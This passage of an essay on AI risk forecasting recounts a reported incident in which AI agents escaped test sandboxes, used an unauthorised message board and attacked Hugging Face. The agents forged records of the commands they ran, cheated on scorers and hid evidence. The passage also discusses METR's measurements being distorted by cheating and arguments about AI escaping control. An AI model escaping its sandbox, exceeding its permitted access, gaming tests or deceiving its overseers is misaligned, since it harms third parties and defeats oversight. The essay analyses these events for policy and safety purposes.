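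Three outside researchers then worked out how many agents had taken part. Two came from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, and they spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 communicated through an improvised message board on the shared service, and about 700 of those joined the attack. To check whether they had missed many agents, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in their files accounted for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board.

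These records were less reliable than a photograph of an airfield. The transcripts record each agent's actions and written reasoning, but in about 7 percent of them, agents had made it look as though they had run a different command. The researchers found only small experiments with such forgery, but a successful one might leave no trace. There was also far too much to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Those agents made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time.

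CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* has since reported that other researchers found a message board of roughly 18,000 messages, which OpenAI's agents had started in May on an obscure German wiki. This hardly affects the count of agents in the July attack, but it shows that the agents' unauthorised communication went well beyond the records that Wijk and colleagues had.

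Accounts also differ on what the attack was for. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the agents were looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's report describes them as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents found a way to generate the secret codes that counted as proof of success. But they wrote in their reasoning that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes, although OpenAI had apparently built no such check.

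This second explanation is more convincing because it accounts for why agents that could already produce the codes went on to attack another company. But 700 agents may not all have had the same aim, and some had asked for material from Hugging Face on the first evening. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, so they could not address the difference. More work on the transcripts might settle the question.

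### Should OpenAI have seen it coming?

The records can show what OpenAI's employees knew, but they can't settle whether the company should have foreseen the attack. How likely an attack looked at the time is a matter of judgment, and how much risk a company may take with other people's computers is partly a matter of values.

OpenAI's report describes several warnings that employees noticed before the attack:

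| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the shared service as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. |
| 5 July | After the service had crashed, staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and began to fix the flaws they knew about. |
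| 7 July | OpenAI restarted its cyber tests. |
| 8 July | Agents got online again and set up a new message board. |

In early July, the question of what the agents had been doing was a puzzle, and people at OpenAI already had important pieces of the answer. But according to the report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not then know about the message board or see why the communication mattered. This resembles the CIA's failure to pass on Mihdhar's visa details. One can criticise OpenAI's failure without hindsight, because someone in the company had written the fact down or could have reported it.

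On 7 July, it was still a mystery whether agents would attack another company once the tests restarted. That depended on which flaws remained and what the agents found when they got online. OpenAI blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which agents with impossible tasks kept trying for a long time and received messages from other agents.

Most of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were ones no model has ever solved. These unsolved tasks make up 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks but 93 percent of those discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

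"Unexpected" is generous, however, because something similar had happened eight weeks earlier, with a milder result. OpenAI reports that on 12 May an agent that could not get a file it needed left a note asking other agents to upload it. OpenAI pieced together much of this history only after the attack, so its staff did not know the whole pattern at the time.

The alert of 27 June, like the FBI warnings before September 11, is less significant if many similar alerts came to nothing. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

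Some criticisms do not depend on how likely the attack was. In the blog post *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, security engineer Horatau (2026) calls the shared service a familiar design mistake. Engineers who build browser sandboxes assume that hostile code will eventually escape, so they add further barriers and monitoring. By that standard, OpenAI's sandboxes would have been badly designed even if no agent had ever escaped.

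Before the attack, two employees also told OpenAI executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The executives replied that testing had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models would come out on time. The newspaper saw the messages, so hindsight cannot have changed what the employees wrote, and the messages are good evidence that executives knew of the concern. Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, wants the management replaced.

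Outsiders had reason to think that such an attack was possible. Barry (2026), writing for Epoch AI in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, says that expert assessments and cyber tests had led the institute to expect models capable of it. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers saw the attack as something researchers had "long worried about". But outsiders could know that models were capable of this without knowing that these agents would do it.

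METR's (2026) review of GPT-5.6 Sol, dated 26 June, is harder to judge. METR reported that the model cheated on tests and concealed misbehaviour, and called the testers' detection of this "a reassuring sign" that OpenAI could catch more dangerous tendencies. According to OpenAI's later account, agents gained administrator access to the shared service on the same day as the review.

However, METR was reviewing Sol, and about 95 percent of the agents in the attack were running an unreleased model. METR also mentioned Sol's attempts to get another copy of itself to hide evidence, and warned that future models might learn to avoid detection. A reader who knows about the attack can find both complacency and foresight in the review.

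### From "could have" to "should have"

OpenAI's report is mostly about what happened. On blame, it says that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Journalists made stronger claims. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* said the company could have acted sooner "to prevent" the attack, which suggests an earlier response would have worked. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said OpenAI had "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* said the company "has admitted it should have spotted" the trouble sooner.

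OpenAI had admitted only that it could have responded earlier. The press conflated this with the separate question of whether it had a duty to respond. But OpenAI's phrase about hindsight is also too favorable to the company, because it suggests that the signals became clear only afterwards, when its own staff had noticed several of them at the time.

Wijk and colleagues avoided this slide, partly because of the terms they had agreed with OpenAI. They answered seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all their transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The events of May, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and the company's own investigation were out of scope. This narrow scope kept their report close to the facts, but they therefore did not examine whether OpenAI should have acted on the earlier warnings.

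### How would an existing model behave in new conditions?

The researchers also had to leave out whether the agents would have done something worse in different circumstances. That question is on the border between a puzzle and a mystery. A trained model is largely a huge set of numbers, called weights, which software uses to calculate a response to any input. The weights stay the same while people use the model, so its tendency to respond in a certain way to a particular request already exists, and a tester can measure it by making the request. The tester may have to repeat the request many times because the software usually adds some randomness.

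OpenAI did an experiment of this kind after the attack, rerunning ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that it uses for ChatGPT customers. It found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. This is encouraging for customers, but a tester who had seen the models in only one setting would have badly misjudged them in the other.

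Testers can try only a small share of the conditions that a model will meet, and they can miss rare behaviour even in those. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of 10,000 and testers run it 1,000 times, there is about a 90 percent chance that they never see the danger. If customers run it a million times, they can expect about 100 dangerous runs. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment.

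Groups of agents are harder still to test, because each agent responds to what the others have written. Wijk and colleagues found that agents on the message board did things together that they could not have done alone, partly because some gave up their own chance of success to run experiments for the rest. Testing one agent at a time would not have revealed this. A company could repeat the test with a thousand agents in a sealed copy of the same environment. But the agents' behavior on the open internet next year would also depend on people and software they have not yet encountered, so it is a mystery even though their weights are fixed.

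### Was it 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270?

Even when testers have a complete record of what a model did, they may disagree about what it can do. METR measures models by their time horizon, which it bases on how long human experts take to complete the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, then finds the length of task at which the curve predicts success half the time. One can write such a curve as:

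probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a human needs, h is the time horizon, and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 11.3 hours and b is 1 (an invented value), the model has a 92 percent chance of completing a one-hour task and a 25 percent chance of completing a 34-hour one.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on METR's tasks than any public model the organisation had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

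| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, and discarding the attempts that involved cheating left it without data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

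All three figures come from the same set of runs, so examining the records more closely would not show which one is right. The right one depends on what the person asking wants to know. A company that wants software written according to its instructions should count cheating as failure. A security officer may care more about whether the model can get round restrictions, and would then see extracting hidden code as a worrying success. But that success does not show that the model could do 270 hours of ordinary programming. METR had to rely partly on other test results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend when it concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research.

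Equal proportional increases in an AI time horizon also do not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for the models as tasks that take 30. It is therefore much easier for a model to progress from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Unlike the number of warheads on a missile, an estimated time horizon depends on the curve chosen to relate difficulty to human time.

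METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In one task, models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A computer can check whether a program runs, but people have to judge whether a test design is good, and they may disagree.

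Records of real work could answer some questions these tests leave open. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that models do much worse on real research than their time horizons suggest. Only the companies can supply such data, and they choose what to publish. Naam says that Anthropic has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders must rely mainly on tests and METR's redacted report to judge how much research Anthropic's models can do.

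## Are the main questions about AI risk mysteries?

The greatest fears about AI concern systems that nobody has built yet, while tests and company records describe only existing ones. Whether those fears come true depends on when AI could take over the work of AI researchers, whether it would then improve at a runaway pace, and how companies and governments would respond to warnings. All three questions are mysteries by Treverton's definition, but each contains puzzles, and a company could publish some of the missing facts now.

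### When could AI automate AI research?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a detailed story gives people specific hypotheses to examine but is less likely to come true than a vague one. If a scenario makes ten independent claims and each has an 80 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 11 percent.

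The group's regular forecasts concern a simpler event, the arrival of an "automated coder". A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. He thinks the event is as likely to come before the median date as after it. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that he and Lifland had moved their forecasts to later dates during 2025.

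That August the group published a new method, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), based on how much AI speeds up programming. It needs three numbers. Kokotajlo's best guesses are that engineers at leading AI companies now write code twice as fast with AI, that the gain (the speedup minus one) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speedup of 20 times. The waiting time is then:

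months left = doubling time × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (present speedup − 1))

With a present speedup of 2, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in about May 2028.

The present speedup is a puzzle, though a hard one. METR found a gain of 4 to 20 percent in an experiment, but thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated their own speedup at about four times in an April survey. The formula gives 44 months if the true speedup is 1.04 and 13 months if it is 4, so a good enough experiment on today's engineers could move the forecast by more than two years.

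No experiment can measure how fast the gain will grow next year. If it doubles every ten months instead of every five, Kokotajlo's 21 months become 42. The pace depends on how many chips companies buy, what algorithms they discover and whether they run short of useful training data. Lifland thinks a data shortage could cause some delay. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, suspects the limit may be how well models reason about evidence and follow their developers' aims. An automated coder would also need "taste", a sense of which experiments are worth running, to be a complete researcher.

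Kokotajlo was struck that the group got nearly the same date from programming speed, company revenue and METR's time horizons. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the numbers for all three methods, and they admit they may have leaned towards their existing views. Their comparison of *AI 2027* with later events is more useful, since they published the scenario first. They estimate that AI has advanced at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. They graded their own work, but they reported misses, such as a Chinese national push for AI that the scenario had placed in mid-2026.

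Another year of data may not settle the matter. A reply on the AI Futures Project's blog says uncertainty should shrink on average but could easily grow. If progress looked slower than expected, the likely dates would spread over more years.

### Would automation lead to runaway acceleration?

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that it might not, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or because AI researchers may run short of something they cannot make themselves, such as chips. The economists therefore ask when AI progress would show "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that it would keep speeding up even if nobody added more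 human researchers or computing power.

The answer depends on the strength of a loop, in which better algorithms produce better AI, and better AI helps to find better algorithms. Suppose that an improvement makes training 1 percent more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, by about 0.065 points. They also estimate that 1 percent more research effort eventually yields about 1 percent more efficiency, since both have roughly tripled every year. To keep the loop going, the extra 0.065 points would have to raise research effort by 1 percent. This means that a full point would have to raise it by about 15 percent:

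1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

The actual figure seems to be lower. AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity in February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speedup in 2026. Claude models gained about 16 points on the index in between, so the speedup was about 9 percent per point (the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09). At that rate, a 1 percent gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of about 0.6 percent, then 0.3 percent, and the effect dies away. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold speedup is very likely an overestimate, which would make the loop even weaker.

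However, the 15 percent threshold is also uncertain. By one estimate they cite, algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, not three. If research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7 percent and the loop is already strong enough. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold again.

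Much of this is a puzzle, because companies know how much computing power they used to train their recent models and how they divide their research budgets among people, experiments and AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on spending for AI researchers. They ask companies to publish such figures so that outsiders could learn much more about how strong the loop is today.

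Whether the loop will become stronger is a mystery, and there are reasons to expect change in either direction. Each point that models gain may help research more than the last, as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. But AI may improve only part of the work. Suppose training needs two processes, each of which uses 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one. If AI cuts the computing power that process needs to a tenth, the total falls from 100 units to 55. Another tenfold improvement reduces the total only to 50.5. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst of progress a growth spurt.

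AI progress could also accelerate on tasks that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, but remain slow on messier work. And people may refuse to provide what the process needs. For example, local opposition helped to stop at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

A company's growing use of AI in research does not prove that a runaway has begun. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes AI that helps with research from a runaway, a sustained process in which each round of improvements makes the next one easier.

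### How will people respond to warnings?

In August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic said the same month that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Warnings can therefore change what they warn about. If a forecaster says that AI will reach some dangerous ability by 2028, and companies slow down because they believe it, AI will not reach that ability by then.

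The AI Futures Project had been unclear about whether its forecasts allowed for people slowing AI down. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but some of its forecasters had assumed that nobody would. Since August 2026 the forecasts have described what would happen if AI advanced as fast as is technically feasible. That makes them easier to interpret, but they no longer predict when anything will happen.

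Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a report that calls for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", so that developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would take perhaps a decade instead of a single year. If governments adopted the plan, it would move the dates by more than most of the technical disagreements discussed above do.

The pauses of 2026 are only modest evidence that this could happen, because they lasted weeks and followed a real attack on another company, which is more persuasive than a forecast. Nobody can look up what the companies will do next time. As with Yeltsin's future, stealing the executives' papers would not help much, because the executives themselves may not know how they would react to a future warning, especially if a rival ignored it.

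### How far do the forecasts disagree?

Other forecasters expect AI to take much longer than the AI Futures Project does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey about artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means an AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists.

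The forecasting website Metaculus had a question in 2024 about whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Its users gave a 96 percent chance, but the question defined success by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agreed with the estimate but thought the definition was too weak to mean much for policy.

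| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median of mid-2028 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Jack Clark of Anthropic, May 2026, cited by Cunningham and colleagues | AI that could build its own successor | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus users, 2024 | AI that matches people in certain exams | 96% before 2040 |
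| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Panel agrees that AGI exists, if it does so before 2100 | Median of 2047 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | Panel agrees that AGI exists, if it does so before 2100 | Median of 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065 |

Part of the gap arises because the forecasts answer different questions. An automated coder has to replace the programmers at one company, whereas AGI has to outdo professionals in every office job and then convince a panel of experts. The expert forecasters' median also applies only if AGI arrives this century. They gave that an 80 percent chance, so their overall probability of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40 percent, not 50.

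Disagreement remains, and some experts may be adjusting too slowly. The institute also asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey began. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. This is a clear sign that experts underestimated progress on one benchmark, but it is much weaker evidence about when AI will outperform lawyers and accountants.

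*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, describes three plausible paths to 2030 instead of giving a single date. AI progress could slow or stop, perhaps for lack of data or energy; continue at its present rate; or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. This is the kind of frame Treverton recommends, though it is too broad to rule out much.

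Such wide disagreement does not prove that a question is a mystery. Obama's advisers disagreed just as widely about whether bin Laden was in the compound, and that was a puzzle. People can also agree on the odds of an event that has not happened yet, such as the 50 percent chance that a fair coin will land heads.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in an earlier set of the institute's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The law of total variance applies here too, with experts in place of information. Suppose half of a panel gives an event a 20 percent chance and the other half gives it 60 percent. The average forecast is 40 percent, so the variance of the outcome is 0.24, of which 0.20 comes from the experts' own uncertainty and 0.04 from disagreement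 between them.

Neither part shows how much a perfect spy could find out. Experts may disagree because they have seen different facts, which they could share, or because they hold different theories about the future. They may also all be uncertain about the same secret. Asking what would change their minds is more useful. Establishing how large the present coding speedup is would probably bring some forecasts of the automated coder closer together. But in a months-long tournament on existential risks in 2022, few participants changed their views, even though the organisers paid them for persuading one another. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to fundamental differences in worldview.

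### Can anyone give the odds of a catastrophe?

Participants in that tournament also estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts gave at least 12 percent, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a probability near zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that estimates of the probability of extinction by AI should not guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from records of similar drivers, but there are no records of events similar to extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining the laws of physics with data on thousands of smaller impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Forecasters therefore have to rely on their own judgment, which a government could trust only if they had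 a good record on similar questions.

They also argue that a forecaster's record would not show whether the forecaster exaggerates rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. They calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first forecaster would get the better Brier score.

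But this assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so most of the difference in their scores is luck. If they answered the same questions, the luck would largely cancel out, and with the other assumptions unchanged, fewer than 100,000 questions would be enough. That is still far more than anyone will answer, but if researchers asked only about rare events, about a thousand would be enough. The lack of similar cases is the more serious problem, because a forecaster could have an excellent record on a thousand rare events, such as coups and plane crashes, and still misjudge AI.

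Forecasters reply that doing nothing is also a bet that the risk is small enough to accept. Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus, defends probabilities for unique events in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). A summary attached to the post adds that probabilities let people hold forecasters to account and can be used alongside scenarios. Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this for private decisions and for milestones such as benchmark scores. They object mainly on grounds of legitimacy. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that an expert's guess of 3 percent is a poor one.

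The principle is a good one, but it also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice. They wrote that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. A reader objected in the comments that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in this advice either. Another reader pointed out that one can first estimate the danger from asteroids as if nobody would try to divert them, and then estimate how much such efforts would help. AI has no such starting point, because people create the danger themselves, and companies try to make their systems controllable as an ordinary part of product development.

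*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes what it considers the median outcome and deliberately gives no probabilities. In a passage that Jotwell quotes, it compares the present to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. It calls on governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, the ability to adapt and recover when something goes wrong. A later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that resilience also matters for harms spread widely across society, and that the word "normal" was not meant to make adapting to AI sound easy.

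The AI Futures Project disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the future as well as about how to forecast it. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and will then overcome the limits they describe. If so, a policy of adapting to problems as they appear may leave too little time. Yet members of both groups wrote a joint article in November 2025, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*. According to a summary, they agreed, despite their different views of the odds, that governments should require companies to be open about their work, arrange independent audits and prevent AI from improving itself unmonitored.

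Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also looks for alternatives in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026). He accepts that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available, but thinks policymakers can ask experts for more than a probability.

### Can the end be clearer than the path?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the worst outcome is fairly easy to predict. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people can sometimes foresee an endpoint without foreseeing the path. Anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water without tracking every molecule. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can be fairly sure of losing, even though he does not know which moves will beat him. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence built with anything like present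 methods to have aims its makers did not intend, and to kill everyone in pursuing them.

This kind of argument works when every likely path leads to the same result. The ice absorbs heat wherever it floats, and the grandmaster can exploit many different mistakes. The argument fails when small events along the way change the result. A pencil balanced on its point will fall, but the direction depends on the slightest push.

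Repeated risks can also converge on disaster, but only if they persist. Suppose that AI carries a 5 percent risk of catastrophe every year. The chance of getting through 50 years is then only about 8 percent. Now suppose that the risk also starts at 5 percent, so the first year looks the same, but falls by a tenth each year as people learn to control the technology. The chance that no catastrophe ever happens is then about 60 percent.

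Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the paths converge for AI. They expect people to adapt as the technology spreads, and one of their readers notes that companies already try to make AI more controllable because customers want products they can control. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that engineers usually learn from their failures, but nobody would survive this one to learn from it. The two sides therefore disagree about whether people can learn enough about stronger systems from the small failures of weaker ones. Tests on current models can provide some evidence, but they cannot settle how a system that does not exist would behave.

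The book's title is also conditional. Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the endpoint, whether anyone builds such a machine depends on how companies and governments respond to warnings, including theirs. A convergent outcome would also still be a mystery, though one that is easy to forecast, as with the ice cube.

### What would it mean to wait for proof?

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described an "evidence dilemma" for governments that want better evidence before they act on AI risks. If they act early on thin evidence, their measures may turn out useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, a sudden advance could leave them unprepared or make it too late to prevent harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) applied the idea to state policy, and Bengio and colleagues kept it central to the 2026 edition of the international report.

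The dilemma is less severe for a puzzle. A government that wants to know whether a company has hidden the results of a safety test can send an inspector and postpone its decision until she returns. For a mystery, the decisive fact does not exist until the event happens. A government that insists on proof of runaway acceleration will get it only once the acceleration has started, and until then companies will continue development on whatever terms they choose.

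Evidence can still change the odds before the event. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and some such frameworks commit a company to specific safeguards if tests reveal specific dangers. This resembles listing the early signs of each scenario, and it depends on the signs appearing in time. Bengio and colleagues warn that the signs may not appear in time, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed.

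A Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the possible harm is severe, but it postpones work on some risks that seem implausible given the improvements now in sight. It expects researchers to foresee those risks before they materialise, provided that safety research speeds up along with AI development. That is also a forecast about a mystery, and it is least reliable if AI development accelerates sharply, which is the case that matters most. Suppose a safeguard takes a year to develop. If companies release a new generation of models every year, a warning from one generation can help protect the generation after next. If acceleration cuts the interval to two months, six generations will appear before the safeguard is ready.

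People who want to prevent regulation can also exploit a demand for proof. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, cite the disputes over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for more evidence helped to delay regulation and protect the industries. The comparison is imperfect because the main scientific questions in those disputes were largely puzzles. Smoking, for example, was already causing cancer, and research could show it. With AI, someone who asks for more evidence may be stalling or may be right that there is little so far. Casper and colleagues propose that governments first make rules that produce evidence, which would help in either case. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are much less worried about catastrophe, also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a priority.

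### Counting the questions and weighing them

The table uses Treverton's definition to classify ten questions about AI risk as puzzles or mysteries. Several are a mix of both, so the table lists the one that accounts for most of the uncertainty.

| Question | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How many advanced chips does a rival's data centre hold? | Puzzle | Someone can count them |
| Can an existing model carry out a certain cyberattack in a test? | Puzzle | A tester can ask it to try, though failure proves less than success |
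| How much does AI speed up programmers today? | Puzzle | An experiment could measure it |
| How much do AI companies spend on AI researchers? | Puzzle | The companies have the accounts |
| Has a company seen dangerous behaviour and kept quiet? | Puzzle | Its employees know |
| How will today's agents behave together on the internet next year? | Mystery | Their weights are fixed, but the people and software they will meet are not |
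| When will AI automate AI research? | Mystery | It depends on future discoveries, chips and data |
| Will automation cause runaway acceleration? | Mystery | The strength of the loop may change as AI improves |
| How will governments respond to the next serious warning? | Mystery | They have not received it yet |
| Will a future superintelligence escape human control? | Mystery | Nobody has built one, and people disagree about whether the paths converge |

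The questions are evenly divided between puzzles and mysteries, but the count means little. Anyone could add a hundred puzzles by asking about the chips in each of a hundred data centres, or add mysteries by asking how each government will respond to a warning.

Judged by importance, the main questions about AI risk are mysteries. Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends far more directly on the answers to the questions in the last four rows than on any inventory of chips. A government could solve all five puzzles and still not know whether a catastrophe will happen.

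It would, however, know much better what to expect, and the puzzles are the questions it can do something about this year. If questions are ranked by how much an obtainable answer would change the odds, some puzzles move up the list. For example, a regulator could demand to know how much a company spends on AI researchers. That figure seems minor next to human extinction, but it is one of those that Cunningham and colleagues need to estimate how close the loop is to sustaining itself.
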